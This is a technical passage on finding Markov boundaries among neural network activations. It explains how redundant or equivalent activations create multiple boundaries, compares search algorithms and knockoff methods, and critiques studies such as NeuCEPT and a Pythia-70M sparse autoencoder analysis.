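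Most arguments that the conditions are mild rely on similar noise. Peters proves that continuous functions give a connected support if each variable has its own independent noise and the range of that noise has no gaps. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) cites Pearl's view that positivity is reasonable whenever there is uncertainty about the data. Violations also look exceptional mathematically. Boege observes that three binary variables with arbitrarily chosen joint probabilities usually have no conditional independences, so the rule has nothing to apply to.

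These arguments are persuasive for gene expression or economic data, where every measurement has some variation of its own. They are much weaker for a network, because its activations have no noise unless someone adds it, and its design creates exact relations between activations.

### Interchangeable activations that are not copies

Deleting duplicate activations can restore uniqueness when the activations are binary. Boege shows that if K, L and Y are single bits, they can break the intersection property only when one of K and L is a copy of the other or its exact opposite. When each variable has three or more values, the property can fail without such copies, so deleting duplicates may not be enough.

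This is why the genes A and B and the trait in the example from Statnikov and Aliferis take three values each. A simpler case with made-up probabilities shows how two genes can be equally informative about a trait when neither determines the other:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the trait is present exactly when A is 2. B is 2 in the same cases, so each gene fully predicts the trait, and {A} and {B} are both Markov boundaries. But when A is 0, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, knowing either gene leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so a search for duplicates or near-perfect correlations could miss this pair.

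The same can happen with two neurons that activate on exactly the same prompts, such as those containing a negation, but with unrelated strengths. If later layers respond only to whether the first neuron is active, the second neuron predicts the output equally well. If they also respond to how strongly the first neuron activates, the second can no longer fully replace it.

This relation is called information equivalence. In *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) define the sets K and L as equivalent for Y given S if each is informative about Y given S, and neither adds information about Y once S and the other set are known. By the chain rule, I(Y; K | S) and I(Y; L | S) both equal I(Y; K, L | S), so K and L are equally informative about Y given S.

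Definitions of equivalence vary slightly. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* requires only that each set be redundant once the other is known, so two irrelevant sets would count as equivalent. It also defines a weaker relation, model equivalence, which holds when a particular learning algorithm makes the same predictions from either set. Measuring information with a restricted class of predictors comes closer to testing this weaker relation.

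Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that the intersection property holds exactly when there is no information equivalence. Therefore, whenever an output has two Markov boundaries, the members found only in one are equivalent to those found only in the other, given the members they share.

The equivalent sets may differ in size. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a variable A is equivalent to C, a four-valued variable B is equivalent to the pair of bits D and E, and F has no substitute. The target therefore has four boundaries: {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}. The number of boundaries grows quickly because each replacement can be made independently. If an output depended on ten activations and each had one exact substitute, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boundaries.

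### Where redundancy in activations comes from

The most general reason activations break the conditions is that they are all functions of the same input. A dataset with 10,000 prompts can produce at most 10,000 combinations of activations, however many units the network has. If each of two neurons takes a different value on every prompt, Boege's graph consists of 10,000 separate lines, the least connected graph possible.

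Rounding the activations can restore connections. With ten bins per neuron, the graph has at most twenty dots, and a single prompt on the other side of a cutoff between bins can join two pieces. Whether the Markov boundary is unique can therefore depend on the bin width.

Multiple boundaries also arise when a layer has more units than the inputs have directions in which to vary. Suppose the inputs vary continuously in three directions, and ten linear units each compute a different weighted sum of them. Unless the weights are specially related, any three units determine the input and hence all the other units. If the output depends only on the first unit, that unit is a boundary. So is every set of three chosen from the other nine, which makes 84 more. Only one of the 85 boundaries contains the cause. Peters's theorem does not apply, because ten activations computed from three numbers have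 no joint density.

In this case the smallest boundary is the correct one. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* makes a similar appeal to parsimony for data in which the variables are shares of a fixed total. It argues that if a single gut microbe predicts a cancer as well as all the others combined, most experts would consider the single microbe more plausible. That judgement is reasonable in biology, but it can be wrong in a network. Suppose one unit computes x₁, a second computes x₂ and a third computes x₁ + x₂, and the output adds the first two and ignores the third. The first two units cause the output and together form a boundary, but the third forms a smaller boundary by itself, even though it is only a proxy for their sum.

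Transformers contain several exact relations of this kind by construction:

- A head's attention weights add up to one.
- Layer normalisation, a common rescaling step, subtracts the mean from a vector, so before any learned adjustment its coordinates add up to zero.
- The residual stream after a layer is the sum of the stream before it and the layer's own contributions, so a candidate set that includes all of these is redundant.

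Relations like these hold on every input, so collecting more data cannot remove them. An investigator can avoid some of them by choosing candidates differently, for example by including either the stream after a layer or the terms that make it up, but not both. Dropping one arbitrary variable from a sum is riskier. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* warns that if the dropped variable is the one that matters, all the others may take its place. Dropping the attention weight at the first position as "redundant" could cause the same problem.

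Duplicated units are the simplest case. If two ReLU units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a positive factor, their activations are proportional, so each determines the other. A network may use only one of them or add both. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* gives an example of adding both, in which the features are X and βX and the outcome is their sum. Each feature alone predicts the outcome perfectly, but both contribute to it, so having two boundaries is not evidence that one of them consists of proxies.

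Sparse autoencoder features can be redundant in similar ways. A large dictionary may split a concept into finer features, such as one for terriers and one for all other dogs. If the candidates also include a general dog feature, perhaps from a smaller dictionary, that feature is on exactly when one of the finer ones is. If the output depends only on whether there is a dog, {dog} and {terrier, other dog} are both Markov boundaries. This has the same form as the four-valued variable and the two bits in the example from Wu and colleagues.

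Features that never occur together can also be equivalent. Suppose every prompt is in English, French or German, and each language has a feature that is 1 for that language and 0 otherwise. Exactly one feature is on at a time, so the French and German features together determine whether a prompt is in English. An output that depends only on the English feature therefore has two boundaries, {English} and {French, German}. Adding Spanish prompts without a Spanish feature would leave {English} as the only boundary, because a prompt with both the French and German features off could be English or Spanish.

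The equivalence between languages depends on the choice of prompts, so new inputs can break it, whereas the architecture fixes the sum of the attention weights, which only a change to the network can alter. An investigator should find out which kind of relation connects two sets before treating them as interchangeable.

### Exact and near failures

So far, two sets have counted as equivalent only if they predict the output equally well in every detail. A small disturbance can break this equivalence. Wang and Wang prove that when an output has several boundaries, adding a little independent noise to every candidate outside one of them makes that one the only boundary. Any of the boundaries can be the one left without noise, so an arbitrarily small change can make any of them the only boundary. Wang and Wang base their impossibility theorem about measures of causal strength on this sensitivity.

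For a concrete case, change the four-activation network so that B copies a different input bit, which disagrees with u on a small random share q of inputs. All sixteen combinations of the four activations now occur, so the distribution over them is strictly positive and {A, C} is the only boundary. The loss from using B instead of A is

I(Y; A | B, C) = ½ · [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

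The factor of one half appears because A affects the output only when C is 1. For the same reason, a disagreement between A and B shows up in the output only half the time.

| Share of inputs on which A and B differ | Information lost by using B (bits) | Chance that 1,000 inputs show no effect on Y | Chance that 10,000 inputs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0057 | 61% | 0.7% |
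| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0007 | 95% | 61% |

If A and B differ on one input in a thousand, then B and C determine the output without error in 61% of samples of 1,000 inputs. Those samples have two boundaries even though the distribution has one, so a search may return A on one sample and B on the next.

An error threshold has a similar effect, which more data will not remove. If the investigator accepts a total loss of up to 0.05 bits, {B, C} passes as a blanket in every row of the table. Strict positivity guarantees a single boundary only when the loss must be exactly zero. With a threshold above zero, several approximate boundaries can exist even if every combination of activations occurs.

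Many different sets of genes predict the same disease about equally well, and biologists have argued over why. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* calls this inconclusive evidence against positivity, because small samples alone can produce the same pattern. Statnikov and Aliferis tested that explanation on simulated data designed to closely resemble real gene measurements, with sample sizes from 300 to 30,000. The number of sets that predicted as well as possible fell as the sample size grew, but from 4,500 onwards it stayed between 160 and 644. After they removed every set that contained another of the sets, between 53 and 279 remained. They conclude that small samples explain part of the multiplicity and that the rest is a property of the distribution.

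An investigator studying a network has a better chance of telling the two apart, because running more inputs takes little compute and the inputs need not be random. If A and B differ on one prompt in 10,000, searching for prompts that separate them is more efficient than waiting for one to turn up. A single prompt on which B and C give the wrong answer shows that {B, C} is not an exact blanket. A failed search, however long, does not prove that A and B are equivalent, although the network's wiring may.

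## Finding one boundary among many activations

The tables for the four-activation network cover every useful subset, but a layer with 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Statisticians have developed two kinds of method that avoid checking them all. Some algorithms add or delete one variable at a time, testing for conditional independence at each step. A newer method, called knockoffs, compares every variable with a synthetic decoy and limits the expected share of its discoveries that are false. When an output has several boundaries, a step-by-step search returns only one, and which one it returns depends on factors unrelated to the network. Knockoffs can discover only the activations that all the boundaries share.

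### Searching one activation at a time

The simplest search starts with everything and deletes what it can. Wang and Wang give this version of it, known as backward elimination:

1. Start with the full candidate set.
2. For each member of the current set, measure its association with the output given the other members, for example by conditional mutual information.
3. Take the member with the weakest association. If it is conditionally independent of the output given the other members, delete it and go back to step 2.
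4. Otherwise stop and return the current set.

If the tests make no errors, the search returns a Markov boundary for any distribution. The full candidate set is a blanket, and by the contraction rule each deletion leaves a blanket. When the search stops, no single member is superfluous. No group of members is superfluous either, because any set that contains a blanket is also a blanket, so if the search could drop a group together, it could drop any one of its members alone.

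In the four-activation network, the search goes as follows if the activations are in alphabetical order and the program breaks ties by taking the first. The numbers are bits of information about Y given the other members.

| Current set | A | B | C | D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | delete A |
| B, C, D | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | delete D |
| B, C | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | stop |

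The search deletes A, which the output depends on, and keeps A's proxy, B. If B came before A in the file, the result would be {A, C}. Wang and Wang's description has no rule for breaking ties.

An algorithm called grow-shrink works in the other direction. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe its steps:

1. Start with an empty set.
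2. Go through the candidates outside the set and add each one that depends on the output given the current members. Repeat until nothing more qualifies.
3. Go through the members and delete each one that is conditionally independent of the output given the other members.
4. Return the remaining set.

On the same file, grow-shrink adds A first because A provides 0.311 bits about Y. C then adds half a bit, while B and D add nothing, so the algorithm returns {A, C}. Grow-shrink keeps the first of two copies, whereas backward elimination deletes it, so two correct algorithms return different boundaries from the same recordings. Grow-shrink finds the cause here only because of the order of the variables in the file, and reversing that order would swap which copy each algorithm keeps.

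### Why parity defeats a forward search

Grow-shrink is much cheaper. To reduce 1,000 candidates to ten, backward elimination has to compute about 500,000 associations, while the number of tests in grow-shrink increases only in proportion to the number of candidates. The saving depends on a further assumption, the composition property:

if Y ⊥ K | S and Y ⊥ L | S, then Y ⊥ (K, L) | S.

In words, if neither K nor L alone adds anything to S, then the two together add nothing. Amini, Aragam and Zhou (2026) note in *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* that this holds for normal distributions with a nonsingular covariance matrix and for any distribution faithful to a graph, but not in general.

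The standard counterexample is parity, the relation that defeated logistic regression in an earlier example. With A and C again independent fair bits, a network can compute it as

Y = ReLU(A + C) − 2 · ReLU(A + C − 1),

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither bit alone provides any information about Y. Grow-shrink therefore adds neither and returns the empty set, although the two bits together determine Y. Backward elimination keeps both, since each provides a full bit once the other is known. The difficulty can disappear one layer later. Here the unit that computes ReLU(A + C) determines Y by itself, so a forward search in that layer would find it.

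Parity can also lead a forward search to a proxy even when the boundary is unique. In one of Wang and Wang's simulations, the output copies the parity of the bits X₁ and X₂ with probability 0.8, and copies X₃ or X₄ with probability 0.1 each. Two variables, X₉ and X₁₀, are identical and match that parity 95% of the time. The only boundary is {X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄}. With perfect tests, grow-shrink would select X₃, X₄ and either X₉ or X₁₀, then stop, because neither X₁ nor X₂ alone would add information about the output.

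Wang and Wang used backward elimination and KIAMB, a relative of grow-shrink, as the first stage of a procedure for deciding whether a boundary is unique. Both performed well on simulated data with the composition property. Backward elimination did much better than KIAMB on data with the parity relation.

### What the tests can detect

Backward elimination has a practical weakness, however. Its first tests condition on nearly all the other activations, and conditional independence tests lose power as the conditioning set grows. A test without power fails to detect a real dependence, and the search then deletes an activation that belongs in the boundary. Averin and colleagues sort current tests into six families, each of which has its own difficulty with activations:

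| Family | What the test examines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Correlation after a linear adjustment for the conditioning set | Can miss nonlinear dependence |
| Contingency table | Counts for each combination of values | The number of cells grows exponentially |
| Regression | Whether a variable improves a fitted model | Depends on the form of the model |
| Nearest neighbours | Conditional mutual information, estimated from nearby data points | Needs large samples and small conditioning sets |
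| Kernel | Dependence after a flexible nonlinear adjustment | Computing time grows with the cube of the sample size |
| Machine learning | Often, correlation between the errors of two learned predictors | Slow, with little testing inside search algorithms |

Twenty binary units have about a million combinations, so 10,000 prompts leave at least 99% of the cells in a contingency table empty. The usual partial correlation test needs less data, but its precision depends on n − k − 3, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the conditioning set. With 1,000 inputs and 999 conditioning activations, the test is undefined.

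No test avoids such trade-offs entirely. Averin and colleagues cite Shah and Peters's theorem that if a test keeps its rate of false alarms at a fixed level for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, it can't detect any dependence more often than it raises false alarms. An investigator therefore has to assume something about the form of the dependence, much as one has to choose a class of predictors to measure usable information.

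Amini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the largest boundary and only weakly on the number of variables. This would help with wide layers that have small boundaries. But the conditions include the composition property and a strictly positive density, so the theorem does not cover layers with exact relations between units.

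Finding the smallest boundary is harder than finding one of any size. Vu and colleagues show that choosing the k neurons with the most information about an output is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of neurons. Their proof starts from the older problem of deciding whether some n features suffice to distinguish all examples with different labels. Finding the most informative set of n features would solve that problem, because one could then check whether the set's information about the label equals the label's entropy. An exhaustive search for the best ten neurons in a layer of 1,000 would check about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

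### Learning the selection

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sequence of tests with a single training run. It multiplies each candidate by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and trains a second network whose output at a certain midpoint is zero exactly when the gated candidates predict the target as well as the full set does. Minimising that output together with a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes the gates of unnecessary candidates towards zero.

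They tested the method on 64 variables in a chain, with 2,048 samples, and scored how well it separated true links from absent ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On nonlinearly transformed data, the version with a general-purpose gating network scored 0.79, against 0.75 for a search based on partial correlations. A version designed for sequences scored 0.97, but it is built to favour links between neighbouring variables, and all the true links in a chain are of that kind. The general-purpose version trained in 30 seconds, while they expected a search with kernel tests to take 24 hours on the same processor.

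Wang and colleagues did not test the method on network activations, and it applies only to continuous variables. Multiplying an activation by a gate of 0.01 removes no information in principle, since a later step can multiply it by 100. Whether a small gate excludes an activation therefore depends on the training and on a cutoff, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.1 in one experiment. If two activations are identical, the criterion gives no reason to open one gate rather than the other.

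### Knockoffs

A search over thousands of activations will make some mistakes, and neither backward elimination nor grow-shrink limits how many. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed a method that does, for any relationship between the features and the output. It needs the joint distribution of the features, and uses it to generate a synthetic copy of each one, called a knockoff. The knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

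- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
- The knockoffs are independent of the output given the original features. Generating them without using the output guarantees this.

If the features are independent, a fresh draw from the same distribution is enough. If they are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ, one can draw knockoffs so that the features and knockoffs together have the covariance matrix

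| | Features | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Features** | Σ | Σ − D |
| **Knockoffs** | Σ − D | Σ |

where D is a diagonal matrix. A knockoff then has the same correlation with every other feature as its original does, but a lower correlation with the original itself. Larger entries in D make the two easier to tell apart, though the entries can't be so large that the whole matrix stops being a valid covariance matrix.

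The next step is to fit a model that predicts the output from features and knockoffs together. A common choice is the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The statistic for feature j compares the size of its coefficient with that of its knockoff:

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|.

Call a feature null if it is independent of the output given all the other features. A null feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are false. For a target rate q, the procedure selects every feature with W_j ≥ τ, where

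τ = min { t > 0 : (1 + #{j : W_j ≤ −t}) / #{j : W_j ≥ t} ≤ q }.

For example, if 40 features have W ≥ 0.2 and three have W ≤ −0.2, the estimated false share at t = 0.2 is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. Candès and colleagues prove that the expected share of null features among those selected is at most q for any sample size.

The guarantee holds even if the lasso is a poor model of the network, but the procedure may then find nothing. A lasso on the individual activations would miss the parity relation above, just as grow-shrink does. Also, because the numerator in the formula for τ is at least 1, a target of 10% means that the procedure selects either nothing or at least ten activations, so it could easily select nothing for an output that depends on four neurons.

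### What counts as a discovery

A feature that is not null carries information about the output even when all the other candidates are known. Wang and Wang call such a feature an essential variable, and prove that the essential variables are exactly those that belong to every Markov boundary. If X is not essential, the other candidates form a blanket without it, and this blanket contains a boundary that excludes X. Conversely, if some boundary excludes X, then X adds no information about the output once that boundary is known. By weak union, X also adds none once all the other candidates are known, so it is not essential.

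Knockoffs are therefore meant to find the boundary itself when there is only one. When there are several, they are meant to find the members common to all the boundaries, which are too few to form a blanket. In the four-activation network, the boundaries {A, C} and {B, C} share only C. A, B and D are all null, so C is the only true discovery. Selecting A would count as a false discovery, even though the output depends on A.

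Exact knockoffs could never select A. Swapping A with its knockoff must preserve every relation A has with B, and A always equals B, so the knockoff must also equal B and therefore A. Swapping two identical columns leaves W unchanged, but the swap must also reverse the sign of W, so W is zero.

Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case where X₃ = X₁ − X₂ and the output depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three variables determine the sum, so all three are null. Candès and colleagues point out that a little independent noise in X₃ would make X₁ and X₂ essential, and advise readers not to be "distracted by such subtleties". Ignoring such cases, like assuming strict positivity, is easier to justify for genetic data than for activations.

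The strict target has an advantage for attribution, though, because its true discoveries are never proxies when the candidates are a complete layer of a plain network. Such a layer determines the output. If an activation in it is essential, there are two inputs on which all the other activations in the layer agree but the outputs differ. Only that activation can account for the difference, so the output must depend on it. As with a unique boundary, this guarantee no longer holds if the investigator leaves out an activation that the network uses.

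### When the distribution is only an estimate

Nobody knows the exact joint distribution of a layer's activations, so we have to build the knockoffs from an estimate. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019) bound how much this can raise the false discovery rate. For each null feature, they compute the log ratio of the probability of the data to the probability of the same data after swapping the feature with its knockoff. If the largest of these ratios never exceeds ε, the false discovery rate is at most q · e^ε, where q is the target rate. With a 10% target and ε = 0.2, the limit rises to 12.2%.

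Their theorem assumes that the true and estimated distributions allow the same values. Sparse autoencoder features violate this assumption if the estimate is a normal distribution, because a sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs and a draw from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero. Counting zeros would then distinguish the feature from its knockoff, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error rate. The actual error rate might still be acceptable, but tests on data with known answers would have to show that.

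Knockoffs can also be applied to a neural network's inputs. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, train a network on the input variables and their knockoffs together, and judge each input by how strong a penalty is needed to shrink its weights to zero. A finished network has no connections for knockoffs of its activations, so this method can't be used on them. Studies of activations have to fit a separate model, and W then measures importance in that model.

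### NeuCEPT: knockoffs for neurons

In 2022, Vu and colleagues applied knockoffs to neurons with a method called NeuCEPT. They wanted to know whether a network reaches the same prediction in different ways on different inputs, and began by looking for the neurons that matter to the prediction. Their objective proceeds backwards through the layers. In the last hidden layer, it seeks the set of neurons with the most information about the logit of the predicted class, subject to a limit such as a maximum size. In each earlier layer, it seeks the set with the most information about the neurons selected in the layer after it:

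S_l = the permitted subset S of layer l that maximises I(S; S_{l+1}).

Without the size limit, a Markov boundary of S_{l+1} within layer l achieves the maximum. But S_{l+1} may contain many neurons, and estimating their joint distribution takes an impractical amount of data. Vu and colleagues therefore look for the logit's boundary in each layer, M_l(Y), by running knockoffs on each layer separately. They justify this with their Theorem 1, which states that M_l(Y) is always a subset of S_l. A neuron outside S_l is therefore also outside M_l(Y), so a limit on false discoveries for the logit also applies to S_l.

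The theorem rests on their explicit assumption that every boundary is unique. They describe the conditions for this as "very mild", but the result can fail if a single neuron is duplicated. Suppose one layer contains a and an exact copy a′, the next layer contains z = a, and the output is Y = z. Both {a} and {a′} are boundaries of z, and both are boundaries of Y. An algorithm may return {a} when the target is z and {a′} when the target is Y. Then S_l = {a} does not contain M_l(Y) = {a′}, and a search with perfect precision for Y has zero precision for S_l.

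Part of the theorem still holds. S_l always contains some boundary of the output, because S_l determines S_{l+1}, which determines the output. But the search may return a different boundary. In this example, exact knockoffs would return neither a nor a′, because both neurons are null.

To test the method, Vu and colleagues needed networks with known mechanisms. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as even or odd. They expected the retrained network to keep separate mechanisms for the five even digits and for the five odd ones. They also trained VGG, a larger network, on ten kinds of object, then retrained it to distinguish animals from other objects. For comparison, they trained new copies of both networks on the two-way tasks from the start.

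They grouped images by the activations of the selected neurons and measured how mixed the original labels were within each group. For LeNet, the groups were purest when there were five, as expected. The pattern was similar but less distinct for VGG. NeuCEPT also consistently distinguished the retrained networks from those trained on the two-way task alone, whereas methods that score neurons by tracing the output backwards sometimes failed to.

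This is evidence that the selected neurons carry information about the original labels, but a proxy could carry that information equally well. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on causation, Vu and colleagues added noise to a layer while protecting the selected neurons, then measured how much accuracy remained. In most tests, protecting NeuCEPT's neurons preserved more accuracy than protecting those chosen by the other methods. If the selected neurons had all been proxies, protecting them would not have helped.

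Vu and colleagues required a precision of 0.90 to 0.98 for LeNet but only 0.4 to 0.8 for VGG, so up to 60% of the neurons selected in VGG could be false discoveries. One run of NeuCEPT took two to three seconds on LeNet and 17 to 26 seconds on VGG, less than the alternatives. However, the reported results come from 50 runs, because the knockoff copies are random and many runs are needed for stability. With 50 runs, NeuCEPT takes longer than the other methods.

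They also applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a required precision of 0.6. Of its "pneumonia" predictions, 60.6% were correct. When they grouped the images by the selected neurons, 91.3% of the predictions were correct in one group of 180 images and 36.7% in another group of 150. Heat maps suggested that the false alarms came from the edges of the image instead of the lungs. A hospital could use these groups to flag unreliable predictions, whether or not the neurons cause them.

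### The Pythia-70M study

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar describes this as the first use of knockoffs in interpretability research, but NeuCEPT used them three years earlier. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled as positive or negative. From the 32,768 features in one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, generated normally distributed knockoffs, and fitted a lasso logistic regression to predict the labels.

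With a 10% target, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 features (25%). Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information relevant to the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The selection is informative, but the claim about the other 75% does not follow from it.

First, the guarantee limits false discoveries, not missed ones. Judging by Enkhbayar's figures, the procedure probably missed some features. W was positive for 332 features, so it was negative for at most 180. If the knockoffs are valid, W is equally likely to be positive or negative for a null feature, so at most about 180 of the positive values should come from nulls. This leaves roughly 150 or more essential features, but the procedure selected only 129, and up to a tenth of those may be false.

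Redundancy can hide many more features. If two features carry the same information about sentiment, both are null, however useful they are. A large dictionary is likely to contain such features. Enkhbayar's knockoff construction adds to the problem because it sets every entry of D to the same value, derived from the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be very small when there are many features. All the knockoffs then closely resemble their originals, so the procedure has little power to tell them apart.

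The response variable is also a dataset label rather than a model output, so a selected feature need not affect anything Pythia writes. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the associations don't establish causal importance. To be selected, a feature only has to add information beyond what the other 511 provide, so it may be a proxy for one of the 32,256 features left out at the start.

The normal approximation also affects the 129 selected features. One of the highest-ranked features is active on only 5.2% of the sentences, and its knockoff would be nonzero on almost all of them. Barber and colleagues' bound doesn't apply here, so the 10% error rate is a target that hasn't been shown to hold for this selection.

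Enkhbayar offers two further pieces of evidence. First, the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rejected ones. Some gap is inevitable, because the procedure selected features for having a high W. Even in normally distributed noise, the average of the top quarter of values would be about twice the average absolute value of the rest. Second, a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but this was measured on its own training data, so it may partly reflect overfitting.

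### Testing groups of activations

Redundant activations can be tested as a group. A group is null if its members together add no information about Y beyond what the candidates outside it provide. If A and B form a group in the four-activation network, then I(Y; A, B | C, D) = 0.5 bits, so selecting the group is a true discovery. Knockoffs can detect this group because the joint distribution only has to stay the same when the whole group is swapped with its knockoffs. The knockoffs of A and B must still equal each other, but they no longer have to equal A and B.

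Forming the right groups is harder. Grouping variables by correlation works for near-duplicates but can fail in the example from Candès and colleagues. There, X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, and if they have equal variance, each has an absolute correlation of only about 0.71 with X₃. A cutoff of 0.8 would leave the three variables in separate groups, and all of them would still be null. For a head's attention weights, which are all related because they sum to one, a single group would avoid the problem, but a discovery would then show only that at least one weight matters.

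A simpler approach keeps one representative of each group and discards the rest. Vu and colleagues report that Candès and colleagues did this with highly correlated features in real data, and their own method can similarly merge correlated neurons before grouping the images. This restores the power of the test, but a proxy can then count as a true discovery. If B is kept and A is discarded, B becomes essential among the remaining candidates B, C and D, although ablating it would not change the output. Keeping the group intact avoids this mistake. The test then shows that the output depends on A or B, which is as specific as the finding can be when the two agree in every recording.

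## Checking for other boundaries and deciding what to report

A search that returns {B, C} does not show that {A, C} would predict the output equally well. Anyone who wants to treat the members of a boundary as causes first needs to know whether other boundaries exist. A few extra searches are enough to find out whether a boundary is unique, but listing all the alternatives can take more searches than any computer could run.

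### Testing whether a boundary is unique

The test uses the essential variables, which are the candidates that add information about the output even when all the others are known. Every boundary must therefore contain them. Wang and Wang prove that the output has a unique boundary if and only if the essential variables together form a blanket.

If there is only one boundary, the essential variables, which are the candidates that belong to every boundary, are exactly its members, so they form a blanket. Conversely, if the essential variables form a blanket, every boundary equals that set, because every boundary contains them and no boundary can contain a smaller blanket.

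In the four-activation network, C is the only essential variable, and {C} leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y. So there must be more than one boundary, and an investigator could conclude this without having found any of them. Either A or B provides the missing 0.5 bits, so neither is essential.

Applying the theorem directly means testing each activation given all the others, and in a layer of 1,000 units each test would condition on 999 variables. Wang and Wang's preferred procedure, Algorithm 2, relies on repeated searches instead:

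1. Find one boundary, M₀, with any valid search.
2. Remove one member of M₀ from the candidates and search the rest for a boundary, M′.
3. Test whether M₀ adds anything about the output once M′ is known. If it adds nothing, report several boundaries and stop.
4. Otherwise, put the member back and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next one. If no member is left to try, report a unique boundary.

If the removed member is not essential, the remaining candidates still contain all the information about the output, so M′ does too, and M₀ adds nothing to it. If the member is essential, M′ lacks some information that M₀ contains. The procedure only needs to try removing members of M₀, because when there are several boundaries, at least one member of M₀ is missing from another boundary and so is not essential.

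Suppose the search in the four-activation network has returned {B, C}. The procedure removes B and searches the remaining activations, A, C and D, which gives {A, C}. B and C add no information about the output to this set, so the output has more than one boundary. If the procedure had removed C first, the search would have returned {A} or {B}. {B, C} adds half a bit of information about the output to either set, so the procedure would then have removed B instead. A boundary with ten members requires at most eleven searches, however many other boundaries exist.

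Wang and Wang tested the procedure on simulated data with ten binary candidates, X₁ to X₁₀, in four settings:

| Setting | What the output copies | Added duplicates | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁ with probability 0.8, X₂ or X₃ with probability 0.1 each | none | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| 2 | as in setting 1 | X₄ = X₂ | {X₁, X₂, X₃} and {X₁, X₃, X₄} |
| 3 | the parity of X₁ and X₂ with probability 0.8, X₃ or X₄ with probability 0.1 each | none | {X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄} |
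| 4 | as in setting 3 | X₈ = X₁ and X₉ = X₂ | X₃, X₄, one of X₁ and X₈, and one of X₂ and X₉ |

Setting 4 has four boundaries, because each duplicate can replace its original separately. Wang and Wang list only two, one with both originals and one with both duplicates. This omission doesn't affect their results, because the procedure only has to determine whether there is more than one boundary.

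Algorithm 2 performed well in settings 1 and 2. In the parity settings it needed backward elimination as its search method, for the reasons given earlier. Wang and Wang also tried two shortcuts that apply the definition of an essential variable directly, and these made errors in opposite directions:

- Algorithm 3 finds one boundary and tests each member given all the other candidates. It tends to report several boundaries when there is only one, because it treats a failure to detect dependence as evidence that the member is replaceable.
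- Algorithm 4 tests every candidate in this way, then tests whether the essential ones form a blanket. It tends to report one boundary when there are several. If its last test fails to detect the missing information, it concludes that the boundary is unique.

Algorithm 2 can make the same kind of error as Algorithm 3, since it also reports several boundaries when a test finds no dependence. The risk is lower because the deciding test conditions on one boundary instead of nearly every candidate. For a network with a deterministic output, an investigator can check the result by looking for two inputs that agree on M′ but produce different outputs, since one such pair proves that M′ is not a blanket.

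### Listing every boundary

Algorithm 2 stops as soon as it finds a second boundary. An algorithm called TIE*, which Statnikov and Aliferis introduced for gene data, continues until it has found them all:

1. Run a base algorithm on all the candidates to find a first boundary.
2. Choose some members of the boundaries found so far, delete them from the candidates, and run the base algorithm on the rest.
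3. If the new set predicts the output as well as the first boundary does, add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other deletions until none are left to try. If a deletion leaves no equally good set, skip every larger deletion that includes it.

In the four-activation network, with a base algorithm that keeps the first of two copies, the search takes five runs:

| Deleted | Set found | Uncertainty left about Y (bits) | Result |
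|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {A, C} | 0 | boundary |
| A | {B, C} | 0 | boundary |
| B | {A, C} | 0 | already on the list |
| C | {A} | 0.5 | rejected |
| A and B | {C} | 0.5 | rejected |

Every remaining deletion includes C, and deleting C alone already left no equally good set, so the search ends.

The method finds every boundary. If a boundary M is not yet on the list, the first boundary found must have a member outside M, since otherwise it would be a smaller blanket inside M. Deleting that member leaves all of M available, so the base algorithm finds another boundary. If this is not M, it too has a member outside M, which can be deleted next. Each step removes one more candidate outside M, so the process eventually finds M.

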